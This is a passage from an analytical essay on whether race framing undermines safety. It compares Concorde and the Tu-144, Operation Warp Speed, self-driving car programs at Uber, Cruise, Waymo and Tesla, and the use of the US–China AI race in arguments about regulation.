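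The Soviet state designed, built and bought the Tu-144 and decided whether it was fit to fly, so no airline could refuse it and no foreign official could insist on a new visor. That might explain the difference between it and Concorde, but the Paris crash doesn't prove much about testing. The crew were performing extreme maneuvers at low altitude, on an afternoon when Concorde had also flown a display, and the French and Soviet investigators never established the cause. If rivalry contributed, it may have been between the two display pilots.

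Some of the Tu-144's trouble was technical. Jean Rech, a French engineer on Concorde, said the Soviet engines had to burn extra fuel in their exhaust throughout cruising flight, which Concorde's didn't. This and a much heavier engine installation left the Tu-144 with about half of Concorde's range. An independent regulator could have delayed its entry into service but couldn't have fixed these problems.

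Soviet officials' actions also suggest that they cared about more than being first. Aeroflot began flying the Tu-144 in December 1975, a month before Concorde entered service, but the plane carried only mail and freight for almost two years before it took passengers. The contrast with Concorde is only modest evidence that outside approval makes a program safer, because the two programs also differed in engines, money and experience.

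### The American program and Congress

In March 1971 both houses of Congress refused to keep funding the Boeing 2707, the Senate by 51 votes to 46. Supporters had warned that the Europeans and the Soviets would take the market. Opponents pointed to the cost, the sonic booms, the noise around airports and possible damage to the ozone layer. The government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and Boeing hadn't finished a prototype.

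Congress was deciding whether to keep funding the aircraft, not whether it would be safe for passengers. Because Congress voted on the money each year, it had regular chances to stop. The race argument failed to persuade Congress in 1971, the same year that British ministers decided to continue with Concorde.

### The Concorde fallacy

Concorde's development was supposed to cost £150 million to £170 million. It cost more than ten times as much in nominal terms, partly because of inflation, a fall in the value of the pound and repeated design changes. The British taxpayer's share was about £880 million. The two national airlines ended up with all fourteen aircraft that entered service, and the governments wrote off most of the purchase price.

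The project gave its name to the "Concorde fallacy", also called the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it, even though that money is gone whatever one decides. If finishing an aircraft would cost £300 million and bring in £100 million, stopping saves £200 million, whether the government has already spent £50 million or £500 million.

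A penalty for stopping changes the sum. If cancelling the same aircraft would lead to £250 million in damages, then finishing it is £50 million cheaper, and a government that carries on is making no mistake at all. In general, it pays to continue whenever

remaining cost − remaining income < penalty for stopping

and the money already spent appears nowhere in the formula.

The British government did face a penalty. According to a history from San José State University, the 1962 agreement set no maximum cost and made no provision for review or cancellation. Christopher Benjamin, a civil servant on the project, asked Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who had done most of the negotiating, why it had no exit clause. Thorneycroft replied that you couldn't start something so big with the French assuming you were going to stop. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, had heard that the British side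 left the clause out on purpose because it expected the French to be the ones to back out.

When a new Labour government tried to cancel Concorde in October 1964, its lawyers advised that France would win in the international court and that damages might reach £200 million. Britain's half of the original cost estimate was only £75 million to £85 million. Even if that estimate had doubled by then, finishing the aircraft and selling none would have looked cheaper than cancelling it. *A Treaty too Far*, a study of the episode, describes the same argument. The ministers were wrong about the final cost, but they did not commit the Concorde fallacy of continuing a project because of money already spent.

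They may have been wrong about the penalty as well. Roy Jenkins, then the aviation minister, later heard strong hints, which he couldn't verify, that the French would have given way if Britain had held out a little longer. M. J. Michell, who joined the project's staff in 1969, came to believe that France's lawyers had expected to lose.

The treaty explains much less about the decisions made in 1974. Denza said that higher oil prices and the loss of airline reservations had by then given Britain a good legal case for leaving. Ken Binning, who ran the project for the British government, recalled that a lawsuit was still a serious worry. But officials in both countries had agreed that the aircraft was not viable. In July Prime Minister Harold Wilson and President Giscard d'Estaing took about fifteen minutes, by Binning's account, to decide that honor required them to finish sixteen production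 aircraft.

### Jobs, Europe and missing estimates

Kelsey (2023), in *When Missions Fail*, looked for other reasons in the British government's archives. Few officials or ministers expected Concorde to make money. In the 1960s they mainly argued about whether the British aircraft industry could survive without it, and whether pulling out would spoil Britain's chances of working with France and joining the European Economic Community. In the summer of 1970, officials made a strong case for cancelling, which they thought would save about £150 million. They warned that continuing until the next year's flight tests would in practice commit the country for good.

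Much of that advice never reached the Cabinet. Geoffrey Rippon, the technology minister and a supporter of Concorde, told his colleagues that it was "too early" to judge. The trade minister's officials had also asked for cancellation, but he avoided the question in his paper. In November 1971, after the government had rescued the engine maker Rolls-Royce and reopened talks on joining the European Community, a new central policy staff advised continuing on political grounds.

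Something similar happened inside the British manufacturer after Champion predicted in 1967, from the record of earlier projects, how much Concorde would weigh and when it would be certified. He came within 5,000 pounds on a weight of 405,000 and was two years too early on the date, much closer than anyone else he knew of. Colleagues called his paper dangerous nonsense, and the managing director telephoned to tell him to tear it up, though the director later changed his mind. NASA's general manager had withdrawn an unwelcome forecast for Apollo four years earlier.

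People in charge who always underestimate the remaining cost can waste an enormous sum without committing the sunk-cost fallacy, because every year the rest of the bill looks affordable and the aircraft looks nearly finished. Michell remembered feeling that all would be well if they could only get over the next hump. There are also traces of the fallacy itself. In 1964 the senior official at the aviation ministry told the Treasury that the project should have been stopped before so much money and so many resources had gone into it. That reasoning was fallacious if he meant the money, which was gone, but he may have meant the workers and factories, which still had to be put to some use.

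Race framing explains the start of Concorde better than its survival. Butler used it in 1962 to describe what Britain would lose by staying out. But after Congress ended the American program, the British and French had lost their main rival, and they continued for the sake of jobs, diplomacy and honor. However, Michell listed technological leadership and European policy as the two key reasons for continuing, and wanting to lead is close to wanting to win a race. In France, according to the flight-test engineer Henri Perrier, the Communist Party always supported Concorde because the Soviet Union was also building a supersonic airliner.

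In 1977 the economist David Henderson, who had worked at the aviation ministry, estimated the combined losses of Concorde and a British nuclear reactor program. Kelsey puts his figure at about £33 billion in 2023 prices. Kelsey concludes that Apollo is a poor model for other countries, because none today has the industrial lead that the United States had after the war. The Political Quarterly reports that a Cabinet minister, looking back on the reactors in the 1970s, decided that being first in a technological race doesn't guarantee commercial success. The spending didn't make Concorde less safe, and for its first 24 years in service taxpayers bore the cost of the race.

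### Operation Warp Speed

On May 15, 2020, two months after the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 a pandemic, President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, a program to develop vaccines. He used moonshot rhetoric, calling it "unlike anything our country has seen since the Manhattan Project", the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2021). The goal, according to Brookings' *Will Americans trust a COVID-19 vaccine*, was to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021.

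Work on the vaccines began before the U.S. program was named Operation Warp Speed. The German company BioNTech, which worked with Pfizer, began designing its vaccine in January 2020, and the American company Moderna injected its first volunteer on March 16.

Companies normally test a vaccine in three phases and usually analyze each phase before paying for the next. In phase 1 they give it to a few dozen people to check for obvious harm and find a dose. In phase 2 they try it on hundreds, and in phase 3 they give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and count who falls ill. They usually don't make large quantities until they know the vaccine works. In 2020, Covid-19 vaccine developers overlapped these steps. Pfizer and BioNTech ran all three phases under one plan, and Moderna began phase 3 in July while it was still following its earlier volunteers. Several companies also manufactured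 doses while the trials were running, mostly at the government's expense.

Suppose a first batch costs $1 billion and the vaccine has an even chance of working. A company that makes the batch before approval wastes $500 million on average, but it can ship doses on the day of approval instead of months later. Early production adds no risk for the trial volunteers, because the batch stays in the warehouse until approval. Overlapping the trial phases does expose more people before the earlier results are complete, and the companies had to watch them closely.

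Pfizer took no federal money for development. The government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, but only if the vaccine won approval, so Pfizer would have borne the loss if the vaccine had failed.

### The standard and the election

The FDA, the American drug regulator, published its standard in June 2020, before the large trials began. A vaccine had to cut cases by at least 50%, and the lower end of the margin of error had to be above 30%. In October the agency added that at least half of trial participants should have been followed for two months after their last dose, since serious reactions to vaccines nearly always appear within about six weeks.

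Trump had said a vaccine might be ready before the presidential election on November 3. The two-month rule made that practically impossible, and White House officials resisted the rule before the FDA published it on October 6. A month earlier, the heads of nine vaccine companies had publicly promised to apply for approval only after phase 3 trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and worked.

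Pfizer had planned to look at its trial results for the first time after 32 participants had caught Covid-19. It dropped that plan after talking to the FDA, and when it looked in November, there were 94 cases.

| Trial | Volunteers | Cases, vaccine group | Cases, placebo group | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | About 44,000 | 8 | 162 | 95% |
| Moderna | About 30,000 | 11 | 185 | 94% |

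The two groups in each trial were about the same size, so the last column is one minus the ratio of the two counts. For Pfizer it is 1 − 8/162, or 95%. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on December 11 and Moderna's a week later.

The program missed its deadline rather than cut the trials short. By the end of January 2021 manufacturers had delivered about 50 million of the 300 million doses. Some of the credit may belong to the companies, which had reputations to protect and might have resisted pressure even without the FDA. But a written standard made it much easier for them to refuse. Morton Thiokol's managers had no such standard to cite on the night before Challenger's launch in 1986.

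### What the name did to trust

Several health experts thought the name Operation Warp Speed made people suspect that somebody was cutting corners. William Schaffner, an infectious disease specialist, told Physician's Weekly that "the very name" worked against them. According to a commentary in The Conversation, republished by Medical Xpress, Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, had the same worry. The commentary also suggests that the name "likely contributed" to distrust, but it doesn't test this.

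The polls show that people worried about speed, but not that the program's name caused the worry. The World Economic Forum's *This is how many Americans have shown interest* (2020) summarizes a Reuters/Ipsos poll published in May 2020, in which a quarter of Americans had little or no interest in a vaccine. Some of them said that the record pace might compromise safety. They could have thought so whatever the program was called, because it was widely known that vaccines usually take years. Trump seems to have mattered more than the name. If he said a vaccine was safe, 36% would be less willing to take it and 14% would be more willing.

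In polling by Third Way, an American think tank, general worry about safety ranked above worry about rushed development. 50% of Black Americans said they would take a vaccine, compared with 76% of white Americans. Third Way connects that gap to a long history of medical abuse, which predates the race rhetoric.

None of these studies randomly varied the name, which would have been inexpensive, so the claim that the name did harm is plausible but unproven.

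Suspicion that politicians were rushing the vaccine may have made the process stricter. The nine companies said their promise was meant to keep the public's confidence, and the FDA had a similar reason to publish its follow-up rule during an election campaign. Both steps would have been less necessary without that suspicion. Boastful language may therefore have led to more care, though the election probably did more than the name Operation Warp Speed to cause the suspicion.

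### Where outside approval falls short

In the clearest contrast to the American vaccines, the Russian health ministry registered a vaccine on August 11, 2020, after its developers had tested it on 76 people and before the large trial had begun. The developers named it Sputnik V, after the satellite. As with the Tu-144, the publicity invoked a race and the regulator answered to the government promoting the project. A later trial of about 20,000 people found that the vaccine prevented roughly 92% of cases, so the gamble seems to have succeeded, though the ministry couldn't have known in August that it would.

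Regulators outside the program's control can also miss dangers. On July 25, 2000, an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal on the runway at Paris. A tire burst, pieces of it struck the wing, fuel poured out and caught fire, and the crash killed 113 people. Owen records six earlier cases of damage to Concorde fuel tanks, five of them after a tire burst on takeoff. None caused a fire. After the worst case, in 1979, the manufacturers improved the landing gear, and the regulators let the aircraft go on flying.

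As with the Shuttle's O-rings, people came to accept a fault that hadn't yet killed anyone, though the British and French regulators had no launch schedule to meet. Five burst tires without a disaster were too few to rule out a chance as high as 45% that the next one would be fatal. British Airways resumed its Concorde flights the day after the crash and stopped only in mid-August, when the regulators were about to suspend the aircraft's certificates. Concorde returned to service in late 2001, with linings in its fuel tanks, and flew for two more years.

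Trials can similarly miss rare harms. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its trial. A reaction that none of them had could still affect as many as one person in 7,000. In April 2021 American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after finding a dangerous clotting disorder in six of nearly seven million recipients. No trial of a practical size would have caught the disorder, which regulators found because they kept monitoring the vaccine after approval.

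Regulators can also come under schedule pressure, as the cluster of problem drugs approved just before FDA deadlines suggests. Delaying a vaccine can lead to deaths, whereas delaying an airliner loses its builders money and leaves passengers on a slower plane. More than a thousand Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 in November 2020, while Pfizer waited for its two months of follow-up. Few doses existed that month, so an earlier approval would have saved some people, but far fewer than the death toll implies.

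## Rivalry between firms: self-driving cars

A company that wants to test a self-driving car on American streets usually faces less demanding rules than Concorde's builders, who couldn't sell a seat until regulators had approved the aircraft. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order recalls, but it had no performance standard for automated driving when the industry began testing, and the states decide who may use their roads. Companies therefore choose most of their own precautions while competing to run the first driverless taxis. Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Tesla all joined that competition but behaved quite differently.

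### Race talk at Google and Uber

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, sued the ride-hailing company Uber for stealing trade secrets. The trial, in February 2018, made public messages between some of the people involved. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer, had left Google's project two years earlier to found a self-driving truck company, which Uber soon bought. Quartz reported that two weeks after leaving, he texted Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick: "I just see this as a race and we need to win". He added that second place was "first looser" (his spelling), then sent a message about finding "all the shortcuts we can". According to CBS News' *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle*, Kalanick agreed with the remark about second place.

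These texts mention winning a race alongside taking shortcuts, which nothing in the Apollo papers does. But the shortcuts may have had nothing to do with safety. Waymo argued that Uber's shortcut was to use Waymo's technology, and in 2020 Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google. New York magazine attributed to him a remark that he was angry his team hadn't had "the first death". That remark would be far better evidence about safety, but The Verge notes that he denies making it.

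Levandowski had also talked this way at Google. In an email to co-founder Larry Page, he complained that part of the team seemed "afraid to ship" and that Uber had a huge business lead, according to Gizmodo. In another message he blamed "risk aversion and lack of urgency". John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, testified that he and Levandowski had different views on safety.

The race rhetoric reflected real competition between Google and Uber. Uber pays drivers a large part of each fare, so a rival with no drivers to pay could undercut it everywhere. Google had the better technology and Uber had the customers, so each company could see itself as falling behind. It was much less certain that the first company to succeed would keep the market, but people at both companies had reason to fear that it would.

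### Uber's test program

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the state's testing permit. California canceled the cars' registrations, and within days Uber moved them to Arizona, where the Phoenix area became its main testing ground. In a company document quoted in Dailymotion's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, Uber gave the "favorable regulatory environment" and the weather as reasons for testing there. Arizona didn't require companies to apply before testing.

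Uber's self-driving cars performed poorly. In one week of March 2017, human drivers had to take over every 0.8 miles, according to internal documents described by Morris (2017). A year later, Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions. Business Insider compared that target with the distances that Waymo and General Motors, Cruise's owner, had reported for California in 2017, which were over 5,500 and 1,200 miles. The comparison is rough because companies counted interventions differently and drove on different roads, but differences in counting alone would not explain such a large gap.

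Uber nevertheless wanted to offer the public a driverless service by the end of 2018, according to The Verge. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* reports that Dara Khosrowshahi, who replaced Kalanick in 2017, had considered closing the self-driving unit. The unit's staff were preparing to give him a ride in April.

Three choices from this period bear on what happened next. Each removed something that might have caught a mistake by the software.

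The most discussed example is the number of people in the car. Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried one operator who watched the road and a second who sat in the passenger seat and made notes on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for the notes and removed the second person. It told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, that this let it put more test cars on the road. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles a pair of drivers could log, and that a safety driver wrote to the head of the unit with concerns. Cruise kept two people in its test cars, according to Fortune (2019).

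Uber's engineers had also set the Volvos' factory safety systems, including automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

The last choice was to delay emergency braking, because Uber's software often flagged hazards that weren't there. A car that brakes hard for nothing is unpleasant and can cause a crash behind it. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act, but it didn't alert the operator at the start of that second. After the wait, the car braked if it could still prevent a collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, without braking hard to reduce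 the force of the impact.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, as one of Uber's cars approached at about 44 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what followed from the car's records.

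| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software takes her for a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The software switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", discarding its record of her movement at each change |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | It decides she is a bicycle, at first standing still and then traveling along the next lane |
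| 1.5 | 44 mph | It sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It sees a bicycle in the car's path, and the one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The wait ends, and the car sounds an alarm and starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator turns the wheel |

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

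The one-second wait, the best-known detail of the case, probably did less harm than the other limits on the software. At the time, the software could increase its braking only gradually. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that without the wait the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the quicker braking that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, a speed most pedestrians survive. Volvo's own system might have saved her. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her path and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the rest, although the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

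### The findings and the race

The NTSB decided that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also found that Uber's unit had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed these failings to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Herzberg's drug impairment, the place where she crossed, and Arizona's weak oversight.

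At Uber's target rate, an operator driving at 25 mph would have had to intervene about once every half hour. That is long enough for attention to wander, and a second person in the car would have reminded the operator to stay alert. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their reviews caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also its safety manager.

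Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving operation, warned executives by email that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". According to Fortune (2018), he wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he also asked the company to bring back the second operator.

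The reasons the NTSB recorded for these choices were radar interference, false alarms, a simpler tablet and the wish to run more cars, with no mention of a rival. Employees told Business Insider that the unit turned off emergency braking partly to impress Khosrowshahi on his ride. If they were right, the pressure came from a boss who might close the project. Waymo's large lead made him more likely to close it, so competition may have contributed indirectly.

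The timing also counts against race talk as an explanation, because Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017 and Kalanick resigned in June, before the switch to one operator began in September. A unit built to win a race might keep hurrying under a new chief executive, but nobody appears to have published a memo in which a manager justified any of the three choices by the need to beat Waymo. The documents provide good evidence of schedule pressure but only weak evidence of race framing.

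The repairs were manageable. Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. By then it had put a second person back in each car, changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and removed the one-second wait. In a simulation, the updated software started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber gave its self-driving unit to Aurora in a 2020 deal.

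### Cruise

General Motors bought Cruise in 2016 and told investors it might bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In August 2023 California let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. Cruise was already expanding faster than Waymo, going from one million driverless miles in February 2023 to about five million by the autumn and opening in new cities. A week after the decision, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state's motor vehicle department had the company halve its San Francisco fleet.

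On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. It then misclassified the collision, tried to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. According to Luu's notes on a later report, they played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, but a poor internet connection disrupted it in three meetings. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud, although some employees knew about it. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first impact. On October 24, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned.

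Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm reported in January 2024. It found no intent to deceive regulators and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). EV inFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry* quotes the firm as calling the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

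The finding about intent deserves some caution. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but has nothing on General Motors' own. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

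Testing the race explanation would require the missing material, because if General Motors was pressing Cruise to open new cities before Waymo did, the evidence would be in its conversations with Cruise. The report's account of Cruise's culture concerns regulators, whom the company treated as opponents, and not competitors. The report also examined what Cruise did after the crash, so it is weak evidence either way about why Cruise had grown so quickly.

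In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis after spending more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. Competition led the company to quit, as Stafford and colleagues' model predicts for a competitor that has fallen hopelessly behind, and quitting is the safest choice for a competitor in that position.

### Waymo's record

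Waymo had been in the contest longest and had as much reason as anyone to want to win. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by its December 2023 safety report it had driven 7.1 million miles with no one at the wheel, a total that Cruise was rapidly approaching. Waymo has since grown far faster than Cruise ever did. Its driverless mileage passed 22 million by June 2024, according to The Verge, and reached 271.3 million by June 2026. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025.

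Waymo publishes its crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers. The table gives crashes per million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
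| Airbag opened in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

The human figures come from police reports of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers weight these figures toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, and raise the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. They do not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

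Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (March 2026) that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo chooses what to analyze, though its counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA, and it lets anyone download them. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars, so Waymo could beat it without being safer than a careful driver in a new car. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, however, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent models, and 92% fewer than drivers in general. The comparison also can't adjust for the time of day.

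The biggest gap in Waymo's safety data is deaths, which the company doesn't report separately because it hasn't driven enough for a reliable comparison. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers covering Waymo's distance would be expected to cause only about three deaths, too few to show whether Waymo does better. But none of these objections comes close to explaining a fivefold difference in injury crashes.

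Waymo has had faults too. In December 2025 it recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. The school district said some incidents happened after Waymo thought it had fixed the problem. A good crash rate makes it less likely that managers expanded recklessly, but it doesn't rule that out, because it measures results and not how carefully they decided when to expand.

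### Tesla and its monitors

In a 2019 example of moonshot framing, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla missed that deadline and opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car to watch for trouble.

Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis in 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) described progress in August as slow. Tesla counted 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July, and *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported over a million by September 3. So Tesla kept its monitors for many months after launch despite its extravagant public promise. Uber, whose promise was less famous, had cut its operators from two per car to one while its cars still couldn't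 reliably drive 13 miles without help.

Tesla's evidence that its cars are safe is much weaker than Waymo's. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim that the head of Tesla's AI work made in July. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would average 1.2 over 380,000 miles and have none about 29% of the time. Tesla didn't define "notable", but even if the word covered every injury crash, an ordinary driver could match Tesla's record by luck.

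By November there were contrary signs. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found that in the latest federal crash reports robotaxi crashes had risen faster than miles driven, and that remote operators had intervened five times. Motorhead is a persistent critic of Tesla, and with so few miles a handful of crashes can change the rate a great deal. In December 2023, under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla had also recalled about two million of its ordinary cars because Autopilot, their driver-assistance software, did too little to make sure drivers were watching while it steered and braked. The NTSB had found the same weakness at Uber.

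### The argument in Congress

Federal law lets a manufacturer sell no more than 2,500 vehicles a year that fail standards written for human drivers, such as those that assume a steering wheel. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have greatly raised that limit. The Senate never passed its own version, and Herzberg's death six months after the House vote gave opponents a new argument. A bill of the same name in early 2026 would raise the limit to 90,000 and restrict the states' power to regulate how the cars perform. It would also require companies to write a safety case, a documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough.

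By then the industry was describing the development of self-driving cars as a race with China. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, executives from Waymo and Tesla both told senators that Chinese companies would lead if the United States didn't. Waymo had been careful and Tesla's evidence was thin, but both stood to gain from looser limits. AI companies also make this argument.

In December 2026, leaders from both parties in Congress also agreed on a bill to block Chinese vehicles. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) presents the bill as a way to strengthen the American industry as well. Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* reports that the ban would last at least 15 years and that the House was due to vote the following week. American carmakers argue that Chinese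 cars could send drivers' data to Beijing, according to CBS News' *American automakers urge Congress to ban Chinese vehicle sales in the U.S*.

A ban on Chinese self-driving taxis in American cities would undercut part of the case for hurrying, because American companies couldn't lose those cities to Chinese rivals, however long testing took. American companies could still lose sales abroad, but that is a weaker reason to accept more danger on American streets.

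### Why the companies behaved differently

All four companies were in the same race, and people at most of them described it as one. A factor they shared can't explain why they behaved differently, but it could have made all of them hastier. That can't be tested with these cases, because there is no comparable company that nobody described as racing.

Waymo tested in Arizona alongside Uber and had the same permission as Cruise in San Francisco, so rules alone don't explain the differences between the companies. The rules did affect what happened after a crash. California could take away Cruise's permits within weeks, while Arizona had given Uber no permit to review and acted only after a death. Rules also influence where companies test. Uber went to Arizona after refusing to apply for a Californian permit, and a company in a hurry will tend to choose the place with the fewest requirements.

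Funding matters mostly through how long the funder is willing to wait for a profit. Google's parent company could pay for Waymo for years without one. Uber was losing a lot of money, and its new chief executive doubted that its self-driving project was worth keeping. Cruise, however, expanded too fast even with one of the world's largest carmakers behind it, perhaps because it had to justify the $50 billion promise.

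The position of each company in the race fits the models better. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the larger a leader's lead, the more careful it can be. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a competitor that is behind but still hopeful gambles. Waymo was far ahead in 2017 and Uber was far behind, so the models would predict that Waymo would be careful and Uber would gamble. Tesla fits less well, because in 2025 it was years behind Waymo but kept a monitor in every car. It may have feared the publicity of a crash more than Uber did, since it had so many ordinary cars to sell.

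Leadership is harder to measure but probably mattered. Levandowski complained at both Google and Uber that there was too much caution and too little urgency. At Google, the project's leaders disagreed with him about safety, and he left. Uber's chief executive agreed with him that second place was worthless and bought his company. Race talk seems to have needed a receptive boss to take effect, and a company with a proper safety department might have resisted even such a boss. Uber built that kind of department only after Herzberg died.

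Hindsight also exaggerates the contrast. Waymo is the careful company in this account partly because its cars have since done well. In September 2023, before the crash in San Francisco, Cruise was approaching Waymo's mileage and had the same state permission, and an observer might well have praised Cruise for its speed.

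## The AI race as an argument about regulation

Executives from Waymo and Tesla told senators that Chinese companies would lead if the United States didn't, an argument that AI companies, defense contractors and politicians of both parties had used for years. Some of these groups wanted fewer rules, some wanted bigger military budgets, and some wanted strict limits on what American companies could sell to China.

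### Who used the race, and for what

Senator Ted Cruz warned at a 2016 hearing that the United States must not give up its lead in AI to China or Russia, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Such talk spread in 2017, after China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, the consulting firm Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon described the contest as at least as important as the space race in a sponsored magazine article.

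In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate after the company Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. He answered a complaint about privacy by saying that restricting American work on technology such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

Others used the race to ask for more government spending. Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI, which won a $249 million military deal in 2022. He told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. A national commission on AI and security, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported in 2021 that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter export controls on sensitive technology. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted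 China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

In 2024, opponents of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, used the AI race as an argument against it. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

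OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025 mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. The AI Action Plan, released that July, said that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" and discouraged states from regulating AI.

The same race could justify opposite policies because people disagreed about what winning meant. Several of Biden's advisers thought the first country to build AGI might dominate the others permanently, so they tried to keep advanced chips out of China. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said winning meant the world would run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but people use it "to unlock" policies that ought to stand on their own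 merits.

### Calls for an AI Manhattan Project

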